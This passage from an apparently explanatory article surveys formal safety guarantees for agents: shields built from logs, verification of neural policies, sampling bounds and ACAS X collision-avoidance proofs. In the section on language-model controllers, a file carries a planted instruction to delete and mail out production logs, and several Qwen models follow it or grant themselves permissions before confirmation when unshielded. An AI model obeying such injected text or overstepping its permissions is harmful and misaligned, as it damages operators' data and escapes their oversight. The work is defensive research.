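The program begins by permitting every action and computes the bound. If the bound exceeds the tolerance, the program calculates how much removing each of the worst-case policy's actions would lower it. It chooses a removal that brings the bound within the tolerance if there is one. Otherwise, it chooses the removal that reduces risk most relative to a penalty, which depends on how often a competent reference agent uses that action in that state. It makes the goal unreachable only if no other removal would help. It then recomputes the bound and repeats. The whole process takes a few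 seconds.

The weighting matters because the way to make an agent safe that forbids the fewest actions is often to confine it near its starting point. The weighted method blocks access to the hazard instead. As a side effect, the restrictions depend on how the reference agent behaves. A new model will be just as safe under them, but they may block the route it would have taken to solve the task.

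### How tight the certificate is

Baheri and Wei tested the method on a grid of 49 cells, where they knew the true probabilities. The middle nine cells are unsafe, the start and the goal are in opposite corners, and moves slip with probability 0.16. Without a shield, the worst policy reaches the unsafe block within 16 steps with probability of about 1. They set the tolerance at 0.10 and built a shield from 12,000 logged runs. The shield's certificate bounded the worst policy's probability of reaching the block at 0.072, and the exact value was 0.009. In 40,000 simulated runs, an adversary that chose the worst permitted actions reached the block 1% of the time.

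The certificate thus overstated the worst case by a factor of eight. Most of this gap comes from limited data. For the same shield, the certificate was 0.189 when computed from 3,000 runs and 0.023 when computed from 120,000. The shield also forbade 50.5% of the available state-action pairs. It would have forbidden 25.5% if the quotas had not required Baheri and Wei to discard surplus observations, so about half of the restriction resulted from keeping the proof valid for logs collected in this way.

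They then repeated the construction on 100 fresh datasets of 2,500 runs each and 100 of 12,000 runs each. The true worst case was within both the certificate and the tolerance every time. It averaged 0.002 with the smaller datasets and 0.008 with the larger ones, because better evidence allowed the program to forbid less.

### Five shields from the same logs

In the file-system sandbox, the agent must obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change in the production directory. It can do harm by giving itself permissions in production before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting something elsewhere and then sending data out. Baheri and Wei built five shields, with a tolerance of 0.05, from the 4,000 logged runs of the competent agent, which never did either. They averaged the results over 200 repetitions.

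| Shield | Certified risk | Risk under an adversarial policy | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid anything seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian, 95% credible | 0 | 0 | 8.3% |
| Plug-in, using the observed frequencies as exact | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Policy-specific | 0, for the logged agent only | 1 | 0% |
| Baheri and Wei's robust shield | 0 | 0 | 4.2% |

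A competent agent completed 99% of its tasks with each of the five in place, so the table does not show how much any of them would hinder an agent that behaves differently.

The two shields that failed did so for different reasons. The policy-specific certificate was correct for the logged agent but did not cover an adversary. The plug-in shield's guarantee was supposed to cover every policy, but it was wrong because the shield assigned zero probability to unobserved hazards.

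The robust shield forbade only about four of the 96 pairs, because an untested action counts as dangerous only if the engineers listed harm among its possible outcomes. If they had omitted harm, the shield would have allowed the action.

### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei ran seven controllers behind a single shield, which they built from the logs of one of them, a scripted agent. The other six were Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, each run at temperature 0 and temperature 1 (temperature sets how randomly a model picks its words). Each controller ran 150 times. In 39 of those runs, the first file it read contained a planted instruction to delete and mail out the production logs. When a model proposed a forbidden call, the shield blocked the call and prompted the model again. It halted the run at the fourth blocked call in a row.

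None of the 1,050 runs ended in harm. The published results for five of the controllers are:

| Controller | Harm without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Blocked calls per 100 executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0 |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 42.0 |
| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% | 43.4 |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 6.5 |
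| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% | 6.1 |

Zero in 1,050 gives 95% confidence that the average rate of harm is below 0.29%. The theorem already gave a stronger assurance for any policy behind this shield, so the runs are more informative about usefulness than about safety.

The 3B model improved the most. Without the shield, it tended to raise its own permissions before asking for confirmation, which was forbidden. When the shield blocked the call and prompted it again, the model often went back and asked for confirmation, and its task success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7%. A shield that ended the run at the first forbidden proposal would also have prevented the harm, but the model would not have gone on to complete those tasks. The 7B model did harm only when attacked. The shield stopped all 39 attacks, 31 of which had succeeded without it, and left the task success rate unchanged.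 At temperature 0, the 1.5B model always started with the forbidden permission change, kept proposing it after being blocked, and never completed the task.

Baheri and Wei write that the certificate "belongs to the *interface*, not the model". It still holds for a new model as long as the environment, the permitted actions, the predicates, the definition of harm and the number of steps stay the same. The success rate can change with the model, and it ranged from 0% to 99.3% behind the same shield.

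Any sound shield has this independence from the controller, so they do not present it as new, but they do obtain it from ordinary logs, which is their contribution. The independence holds only if the predicates capture everything that matters, which they could test but not prove. They found no sign of a missing fact in any of the 15 sandbox pairs with enough data, and when they dropped the confirmation predicate, 4 of 7 pairs failed the test. Some predicates are also harder to check than a file path. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) gives the example of whether a message contains personal information, which only a fallible judge can decide.

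### Policies that come to depend on the shield

A critic could object that a shield hides how safe the policy would be without it. The 7B model had no accidents with the shield, but it followed most of the planted instructions without it. If a later update made the model less safe, there would still be no accidents with the shield, so the operator might not notice.

Training behind a shield can even cause the deterioration. Könighofer and colleagues trained agents to play a two-player version of the game Snake with and without a shield. In most experiments, the policies trained with a shield behaved less safely on their own than those trained without one. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a bad move cannot learn from them to avoid it. Penalising the agent for each blocked move did not solve the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*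 (2022) likewise warns that suddenly switching off a shield exposes the agent's overreliance on it, and proposes applying the shield less and less often so that the agent incurs some penalties while still partly protected.

The guarantee applies to executed actions, not the policy's intentions, and it limits the harm from those actions however bad the proposals become. A post-shield can also record everything it blocks, so the deterioration need not stay hidden. In Baheri and Wei's experiment, the smaller models had between 31 and 47 blocked proposals per 100 executed calls and the 7B model had about 6, so the operator could have told them apart without an accident. A sudden rise in blocked proposals after an update would be a reason to investigate, although it might also mean that attacks had become more frequent. Pre-shielding gives no such warning because the policy chooses only from permitted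 actions.

This answers the objection as long as the shield stays in place and the harm is one it was built to prevent. Blocked calls don't reveal whether the policy behaves badly in ways the shield's rules don't cover. If somebody moves the policy to a system without the shield, the old certificate doesn't show what the policy will do there, so they need evidence about the policy itself.

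## Verifying one trained policy

The most direct evidence about a policy is its own probability of harm, H(π₀, T). Calculating it requires one change to the worst-case recursion, which now averages over the actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each one, instead of picking the most dangerous action.

### The Markov chain that a policy induces

Once the policy π is fixed, the probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

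P_π(s′ | s) = Σ_a π(a | s) P(s′ | s, a).

These probabilities define the induced Markov chain, which contains only the states that π can reach. Let h_k(s) be the probability that π enters the unsafe set within k steps of s. It equals 1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere when no steps remain. Otherwise

h_k(s) = Σ_{s′} P_π(s′ | s) h_{k−1}(s′).

The maintenance agent's trained policy never deletes, so the chain does not include that action. At each step the probability of harm is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The server survives ten steps with probability 0.995¹⁰, so the risk is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 0.049. At a tolerance of 0.05, the policy passes with all three actions still available. The worst-case risk over all policies was 1, and it was still 0.40 after the operator removed the delete command.

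The formula assumes that the policy depends only on the current state. If the policy also uses memory, that memory must be included in the state, which makes the chain larger.

### Building the chain by querying the network

Gross and Spieker build the induced chain for neural networks that choose their actions at random. Their program starts in the initial state and queries the network for its action probabilities. It adds every state that an action with nonzero probability could lead to, then queries the network in each new state, until no more appear. It then multiplies the probability of each transition by the probability of the action that causes it. If the policy moves up with probability 0.3, and moving up leads to a certain square with probability 0.2, that transition gets probability 0.06. The model checker Storm then checks the finished chain.

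They compared the results with two alternatives: following only the policy's likeliest action in each state, and fixing no policy at all.

| Game and event | Likeliest action only | Full trained policy | Maximum over all policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing the road safely | 0.7 (2.5 s) | 0.7 (11 s) | 1 (0.06 s) |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 0.84 (1.5 s) | 0.84 (1,325 s) | 1 (2 s) |
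| Crazy Climber: collision at any time | 0 (146 s) | 1 (1,313 s) | 1 (0.4 s) |

The last row, Crazy Climber, shows how badly the shortcut can fail. In this game, a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. A player who always took the policy's most likely action would never be hit, but the trained policy sometimes takes other actions, and over an unlimited climb it is certain to be hit. Similarly, a language model at temperature 0 is a different policy from the same model at temperature 1, so a safety result for one does not apply to the other.

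The method works for a network of any size because the program runs the network without analysing it. The number of states limits the method. In all three games, the trained policy could reach every state that any policy could reach, so checking only that policy removed some transitions but no states. The method also requires finite lists of states and actions and a policy without memory. A language-model agent technically has no memory if the state is its whole transcript, but nobody can list all the transcripts.

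### Bounding a network's output over a region

If there are too many states to query one by one, a verifier has to reason about a whole region of inputs at once. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle straight ahead. Its network must not choose "forward" for any sensor reading within a certain distance of the expected one, and there are infinitely many such readings.

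Most of the methods bound the network's output layer by layer. Take a tiny network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z), the standard building block of such networks, is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose that an output above 1.5 would be unsafe.

Interval bounds treat each neuron separately. The two neurons each lie between 0 and 1, so the bound on their sum is 2, which is not enough to prove safety. This bound is loose because the first neuron equals 1 only when x = 1, and the second only when x = −1.

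Linear bounds express each term's limit as a function of x. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. x cancels when we add the bounds, so the sum is at most 1 and the output is safe.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. If x is at least 0, the output is x, and if x is negative, the output is −x. The output is at most 1 in both cases. In larger networks the linear bounds are often too loose on their own, so a verifier combines them with splitting until every case is settled or time runs out. Fifty neurons that could each be on or off can produce as many as 2⁵⁰ cases, about a quadrillion, although good bounds eliminate most of them early.

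Interval bounds get worse with depth. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) used them for some intermediate steps in networks with 256 neurons per layer. The final bounds differed from those computed with linear bounds throughout by less than 6 in four-layer networks and by more than 700 in a six-layer network.

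All three methods are sound, meaning they never prove a false property. Without splitting, they are incomplete, so a proof of a true property may fail because the bounds are loose.

### Why one policy can be harder than all of them

Checking such properties of a ReLU network is NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every NP-complete problem in polynomial time. The proof converts logical formulas into networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of test problems built this way. Each is a random formula with up to 100 true-or-false variables, converted into a network with one hidden layer. The network's first output can reach 1 on valid inputs only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. An algorithm that could quickly verify any network could therefore also quickly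 determine whether any such formula can be made true.

For a finite model, by contrast, the all-policies question takes polynomial time. One policy seems harder to check than all policies together partly because the two problems measure size differently. The worst-case recursion is polynomial in the number of states, which it handles one by one. If an engineer can list the states, checking a single policy is also polynomial, since it takes one run of the network per state and then a pass through the chain. Network verification becomes hard when there are too many inputs to list, and the worst-case recursion then becomes difficult too.

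If a dangerous action is available in a state, the worst-case recursion assumes that the policy takes it. A single-policy proof has to establish that the network never takes it, or how often it does, which requires analyzing the network.

### From one decision to a whole run

A proof that the robot never drives forward into an obstacle doesn't bound H, because it concerns a single decision. Sasaki (2026) draws this distinction between two annual competitions, one of which tests the outputs of networks in isolation, while the other tests the behaviour of a physical system controlled by a network.

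In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) bound H for systems with continuous states and policies that choose actions probabilistically. They divide the state space into regions, such as rectangles of position and speed. For each region, they calculate the lowest and highest probability the network could give each action by solving an optimisation problem with a binary variable for each ReLU. If these limits are far apart, they split the region and recalculate.

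The result is an interval Markov decision process, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. Robust value iteration then gives an upper bound on the risk. The calculation again takes a maximum even though the policy is fixed, this time because the model no longer records exactly where in a region the system is.

The way they draw the regions can affect the bound more than the policy does. One of their networks controls a car that follows another at close range, and they bound its risk of a collision within seven steps. With coarse rectangles and a shortcut that merges overlapping regions, they got a bound of 0.62 in 29 minutes. With finer octagons and no merging, they got 0.031 in 152 minutes. The true risk is therefore at most 0.031, so the first bound overstated it at least twentyfold. A high bound on a single policy may be as uninformative about its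 real behaviour as a worst case over all policies.

These networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons, and the horizons ranged from 6 to 20 steps, typically the longest that could be checked within three hours.

### Outcomes with and without known probabilities

Engineers sometimes know the probabilities of some outcomes but only that others are possible. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann (2026) handle both kinds over an unlimited time horizon, averaging over outcomes with known probabilities and assuming the worst case for the rest. The policy is deterministic and stays fixed throughout.

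Their program groups states by yes-or-no tests, such as whether x + y is at most 1. It keeps a transition between groups only if the policy would choose the corresponding action in at least one state of the first group. This simplified model contains every danger in the real system and possibly others, so if the model is safe, the policy is safe.

If it is not, the program examines the dangerous paths. A path may be an artefact, for instance because the policy chooses the fatal action only in a state it never reaches. In that case, the program adds a test that separates this state from its neighbours and starts again. A set of paths can also mislead if each path is possible but they begin in different starting states, because their probabilities then cannot be added together. The process eventually ends because there are finitely many states.

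The program often reached the limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, and it completed its analysis for 16 of 32 test cases. The networks had two hidden layers of 16 to 64 neurons. In one completed case, a policy moves four blocks that sometimes drop onto the table, and having too many blocks on the table counts as harm. After about two hours, the program placed the risk between 0.17 and 0.19. For several other policies, it could only establish that the risk was between 0.1 and 1.

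Vinzent and colleagues also translated the networks into the input languages of five general model checkers, including PRISM and Storm. Storm solved one case and the others solved none. Querying the network in every state, as Gross and Spieker do, was not possible here because there were too many states to list.

### Faults

A policy can make the mistake that leads to a failure before its last action. For instance, the car on the road divided into cells errs when it accelerates at speed 2 with five cells left, one step before the crash.

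Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, work without probabilities, so an outcome is either possible or impossible. A state is safe if some policy is sure to avoid failure from there. They call a policy's error a fault, which is a safe state paired with an action the policy takes there that could lead to an unsafe state.

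The definition combines a claim about one policy with the claim that a safe policy exists. If a car starts so close to the wall that no driver could stop, the crash involves no fault, and retraining the policy would not help. A policy that starts in a safe state and has no faults in any state it can reach never fails, because it never leaves the safe states. A maximally permissive shield would block exactly the actions that make up faults.

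To find faults, engineers run the policy until it fails, then check each state along the way to see whether a safe policy exists from there. The obvious method works backwards from the failure states, as in shield synthesis, and takes time proportional to the number of transitions. It ran out of memory on the problems tested, which had up to 80 variables and far too many failure states to list.

Schmalz and Jain instead start with some policy, look for a way it could fail, and change its action only where necessary. If they arrive at a policy that cannot fail, they have shown that the state is safe without looking at most of the other states. The method settled almost all of the test cases within a second. But it does not verify the trained policy, because there may be faults on paths that the test runs never took.

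### The largest networks so far

The 2025 verification competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The networks for aircraft collision avoidance were at the small end, with 13,000. The largest was VGGNet16, an image classifier, whose test problems ranged from changes to a single pixel to small changes to all 150,528 input values. The two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had only 68,000 and 76,000 parameters.

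A large parameter count does not always make a network hard to verify. One family of image-generating networks had up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that could vary. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certified predictions of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues know of no earlier end-to-end verification at that size. The certificates cover small changes to the numbers that represent the input words. These changes were typically 3% to 7% of what it would take to turn one token (a word or part of a word) into another, so the certified region contains no other actual text. The certificates are weaker than a full proof because they rest partly on an error estimate from samples,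 which Zhang and colleagues double for safety. On a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, the method certified 41% of cases and took about 45 minutes for each.

Memory is a major obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that a single layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons takes up 4 gigabytes before the verifier has stored any bounds. Splitting the weights between two processors cut peak memory by 34% to 39% in their tests of wide networks. With branch and bound, however, most of the memory went to the adjustable slopes that the verifier keeps for each neuron, and splitting the weights does not reduce the memory those slopes use.

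Even a completed proof may not describe the deployed program exactly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* points out that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas real networks round their numbers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). An output very close to the limit can be safe on one machine and unsafe on another.

### Why language models are tested by sampling

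The models behind current agents are hard to verify partly because they are many times larger than GPT-2. Marzari and colleagues note another difficulty, which is that attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate words to one another, is not made up of the straight-line pieces that most verifiers rely on. The input is also a history of varying length rather than a fixed set of sensor readings. A bound on H would require a model of everything the agent's tools might return as well. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) says that existing verification of language models relies primarily on probing and testing.

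Testing requires only the ability to run the agent and to recognise harm. Suppose that each test episode, a complete run of the agent, independently ends in harm with probability p. The probability that n episodes all end without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). This falls to 0.05 when np = ln 20, or about 3. So if p were above 3/n, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. After n clean episodes, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

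p ≤ 3/n, approximately.

With 150 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is 2%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean episodes, and lowering it to one in a million takes three million. A single failure in n episodes raises the bound to about 4.7/n, or 3.2% for 150 episodes.

Sampling is especially inefficient when the risk is close to the tolerance. The maintenance agent's risk is 0.0489, just under the tolerance of 0.05. This can be calculated from the induced chain in one line of arithmetic, but the operator would typically need about 100,000 test runs to establish it by sampling.

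The bound applies only to the policy that was tested, so a new version needs new episodes. It also applies only to situations drawn from the same distribution as the tests. Baheri and Wei's 7-billion-parameter model did no harm in 111 unshielded runs without a planted instruction, which alone would have supported a bound of 2.7%, but its rate of harm under attack was 79%.

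## Aircraft collision avoidance verified both ways

An aircraft collision avoidance system needs only a few numbers as input, such as the distance and vertical speed of a nearby aircraft, whereas a language-model agent takes in a growing transcript. The small input makes proofs feasible, and researchers have attempted both kinds of guarantee for one such system, ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X). When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X advises the pilot to climb, descend or limit the aircraft's vertical speed. It is the successor to TCAS, which large airliners must carry today. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes both systems as accepted international standards.

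TCAS is a set of hand-written rules. According to Katz and colleagues, even small changes to it require extensive analysis, because their effect on the collision risk is hard to predict. ACAS X instead uses a table that a computer calculates from a Markov decision process. The process assigns a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to disturbing the pilot, and the table lists the expected score of each advisory in each state. In flight, the system picks the advisory with the highest score. The table is therefore the policy, and recalculating it produces a new policy.

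The harm here is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

### Safe regions that do not depend on the table

For *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked with the development team while it was still revising the table. They began with a proof that does not involve the table. For each advisory, they determined the safe region, the set of encounters in which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision.

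Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes the pilot accelerates upward at a quarter of gravity or more until the aircraft reaches that speed. The pilot may climb faster than this but not slower, so for an intruder at the same altitude, only the slowest permitted climb needs checking.

An aircraft that starts in level flight has climbed at least 25t − 39 feet after t seconds, once it has reached the required speed. Its climb therefore exceeds 100 feet after 5.6 seconds. An intruder in level flight that approaches head-on at 500 feet per second covers 2,800 feet in that time, and it must still be at least 500 feet away. The advisory is therefore safe if the intruder starts more than about 3,300 feet away. If the pilot takes three seconds to react, and might accelerate downward at a third of gravity in the meantime, the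 required distance grows to about 9,000 feet.

Jeannin and colleagues expressed the whole encounter as a formula in differential dynamic logic, a language for proofs about systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. In words, the formula is this:

In each cycle, the system keeps its current advisory or switches to any other whose safe region contains the intruder, the pilot complies in any permitted way, and both aircraft fly on. If the intruder starts in the safe region of some advisory, no near mid-air collision occurs, however many times this cycle repeats.

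The proof is by induction, as it was for the car and the wall. While the pilot complies, the intruder stays in the safe region of the current advisory, and the system may switch only to an advisory whose safe region also contains the intruder. The theorem prover KeYmaera checked the proof.

The safe regions form a control envelope, which gives an all-policies guarantee without a time limit. The guarantee covers any table, neural network or other policy that issues only advisories the envelope permits. The formula leaves the pilot's reaction time, the accelerations and the size of the forbidden zone as symbols, so engineers can change these values without a new proof.

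The guarantee assumes that both aircraft fly straight when seen from above, that the intruder never changes its vertical speed, and that the sensors are perfect. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) treat the encounter as a game between two pilots, in which the intruder can manoeuvre within limits. They prove that the other pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. Jeannin and colleagues' theorem covers every manoeuvre that complies with the advisory, but only against an intruder that flies straight.

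### Comparing version 13 with the safe regions

The all-policies guarantee applies to a particular table only if the table's advisories stay within the envelope. Jeannin and colleagues checked this for version 13, the most recent at the time. The table covers a grid of 648,591,384,375 points, which combine distances, speeds, angles and previous advisories. At each point, a program looked up the table's advisory and evaluated the formula for that advisory's safe region. This takes only simple arithmetic, because the proof already accounts for everything that could happen later in the encounter.

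| Result | Pilot reacts after 3 seconds | Pilot reacts immediately |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory safe, or no safe alternative | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
| Counterexample | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

A counterexample is a point where the table's advisory fails the check but another would pass. The 97.7% therefore includes encounters that no advisory could resolve, such as two aircraft already too close to avoid each other, so the share of points with safe advice is lower.

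One of the counterexamples with an immediate reaction exposed a real flaw. The pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. An intruder is 4,000 feet ahead and 1,200 feet higher, descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap is closing at 180 feet per second. If nobody intervenes, the two aircraft are at the same altitude after 12 seconds, still about 1,800 feet apart horizontally. When they pass, they are about 1,000 feet apart vertically.

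Version 13 issued an advisory not to climb. If the aircraft levels off at once, it rises only another 155 feet, but the intruder then descends almost to the same altitude and passes within 67 feet vertically. The advisory causes a near mid-air collision that would not otherwise have happened. The main cause was the table's inaccurate estimate of when the aircraft would meet, which the development team began to improve.

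*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team's own simulations independently found a very similar case. The proof's advantage was that the comparison covered every point on the grid, whereas simulations cover a sample of encounters.

The comparison is still weaker than the proof it relies on. In flight, ACAS X interpolates between grid points, so an advisory can score highest between several points without scoring highest at any of them. It also adjusts the scores for other factors, such as distance to the ground. Jeannin and colleagues did not check these steps, and they call the comparison a thorough test of the table, not a verification.

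### Advisories that the system can still correct

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples may be false alarms. The check requires each advisory to be safe even if the system never strengthens or reverses it. ACAS X is designed to disturb pilots as little as possible, so it often starts with a mild advisory, such as "do not climb", and issues a stronger one later if the danger remains. When Jeannin and colleagues turned counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, it resolved many of them by strengthening the advisory later. The system's designers told the researchers the original check was too restrictive.

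They therefore defined a second condition. An advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can make it safe. The idea resembles the viability kernel, since the system may take any step that leaves it a safe choice afterward. To check this, a program computes the highest and lowest paths the aircraft could have followed by the time the pilot responds to a second advisory. It then tests whether the strongest available climb or descent would prevent a collision from there.

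Jeannin and colleagues repeated the comparison for 16 combinations of reaction time and acceleration, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, or at most 0.14% of the grid.

In one remaining case, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 300 feet apart vertically. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The aircraft is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute and the strongest advisory is for only 2,500, so descending faster cannot avoid the intruder. By the time the pilot could respond to a second advisory, it is too late to climb. An immediate instruction to climb would have prevented the collision.

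An advisory can fail the second condition and still be safe, so even these cases may not all be dangerous. But they are much more useful to the designers than the first set, because they show decisions that the system may be unable to correct.

### Checking neural networks against the same envelope

The tables are too large to store on current aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw output of the calculation at hundreds of gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in compressed form. A network makes errors of its own, so comparing the envelope with the original table does not show that the network is safe.

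*Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) checked networks against straight-edged approximations of the safe regions and found thousands of unsafe advisories. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) introduced a way to use the exact regions.

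Their method also works for the car heading for a wall, whose envelope permits acceleration only beyond a distance from the wall that depends on the car's speed. A verifier searches for a speed and distance at which the car can still stop but the network breaks this rule by accelerating. If it proves that there are none, the network is an admissible policy, and the proof about the envelope applies to it. The verifier checks only single decisions, without simulating the car, but the guarantee holds for unlimited time because the earlier proof covers the car's motion.

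Envelopes for moving vehicles often contain squared terms, such as the square of the car's speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues enclose each curve between straight lines, run an existing verifier, and check any counterexample against the original curve. They also divide the problem so the verifier does not analyse the same inputs repeatedly. For the aircraft networks, this produced about 19,000 queries, whereas a naive division could have produced up to 39 trillion.

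They tested networks from VerticalCAS, an open-source prototype loosely modelled on ACAS X. Each has six layers of 45 neurons, and the system chooses between them according to its previous advisory. The results for intruders in level flight were:

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved safe | 0.35 | None |
| Do not descend | Proved safe | 0.28 | None |
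| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Counterexamples | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Counterexamples | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Counterexamples | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Counterexamples | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Counterexamples | 3.66 | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Counterexamples | 4.45 | 7,846 |

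In one counterexample, the network changes the system's advice to the pilot from climb to descend, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later.

The two positive results are limited. Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict", the output that means no action is needed, so the proofs do not cover a failure to warn the pilot. When they allowed the intruder to climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two cases as well. The system also switches networks when its advisory changes, so a guarantee for a whole encounter would require every network to pass.

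Later advisories might correct some of the failures behind the negative results, because the analysis used the strict envelope, in which each advisory must be safe even if the system never changes it. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), which introduced VerticalCAS and a horizontal counterpart, reported that a reachability analysis had verified both as safe. Teuber and colleagues describe the earlier proofs and refutations for these networks as covering special cases.

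### Collisions found without an envelope

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, also issues turn advisories. An early prototype used 45 neural networks with 300 neurons each, and these have become a standard test for verification programs. The 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues describe still included them, with ten properties to prove and 116 seconds for each of 186 problems. One property requires the network to order a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. This rule covers a single decision and is not part of a proved envelope, so a network could satisfy all ten properties and still cause a collision.

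Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed complete encounters instead. They rounded the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid so the networks had finitely many inputs. Their program started from every possible collision and worked backward one second at a time. At each step, it ran the networks to find which earlier states would have produced the required turn. If it could trace a collision back to a point where the aircraft were still out of range of each other, the rounded system was unsafe. They then replayed the encounter without rounding.

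The analysis assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system. The program still found collisions within about a minute, and the original networks also had collisions. In one encounter, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path, but the networks' output turns it back into that path.

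This is stronger evidence against a policy than a failed conformity check, because a network that leaves the envelope may still avoid every collision, while these networks collide in the model.

Bak and Tran then looked for conditions in which they could prove safety, and succeeded for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof covers the system with rounding, so it would apply in practice only if the aircraft's software included the rounding step. The original networks failed again at slightly lower speeds, with a collision at 964 feet per second.

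Random simulation would probably have missed that case. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, batches of 1.5 million simulations averaged 0.07 collisions each. In all 150 million of these simulations, no collision involved an aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

### New versions under an existing proof

Version 13 was a development table and the networks were research prototypes, so their failures are not evidence about the systems that aircraft carry today. The failures do show how the two kinds of guarantee can work together. Jeannin and colleagues' proof about the envelope applied to version 13 and to networks developed years later. But it could not show whether any of those policies stayed within the envelope, so each new version needs either a conformity check before release or a filter while it runs.

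A conformity check can take much less computation than a new safety proof because it leaves out the aircraft's motion. The eight VerticalCAS cases took about 28 hours on a laptop processor. For each of the six that failed, the first counterexample appeared within an hour and a half, which would be early enough to stop a faulty release. However, running time rises quickly with network size, and the largest networks that Teuber and colleagues had verified contained 270 neurons.

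A filter does not depend on the size of the network. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking each advisory in flight against the safe regions and replacing any that failed. They also considered building the regions into the calculation of the table, or adding them to the score adjustments that ACAS X already makes in flight. The filter offers the clearest guarantee, but it requires an extra decision-making component and a rule for encounters in which no advisory passes. Such encounters made up about 2% of the grid in the 2016 comparison.

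*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses one proved envelope for highway driving both to monitor a network as it runs and to verify it in advance. *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications* (2020) instead designs the network so that its advisories always meet the safeable condition.

Christensen and colleagues correct the network with a second, smaller table. They run the network at every point of the original table and store the original entry wherever the network's output differs. In the designs they recommend, the network reproduces at least 97% of the entries, and the small table supplies the rest. A new network needs only a new list of corrections. But the combined system matches the original table exactly at the grid points, including any unsafe advice, so the original table still has to be checked against an envelope.

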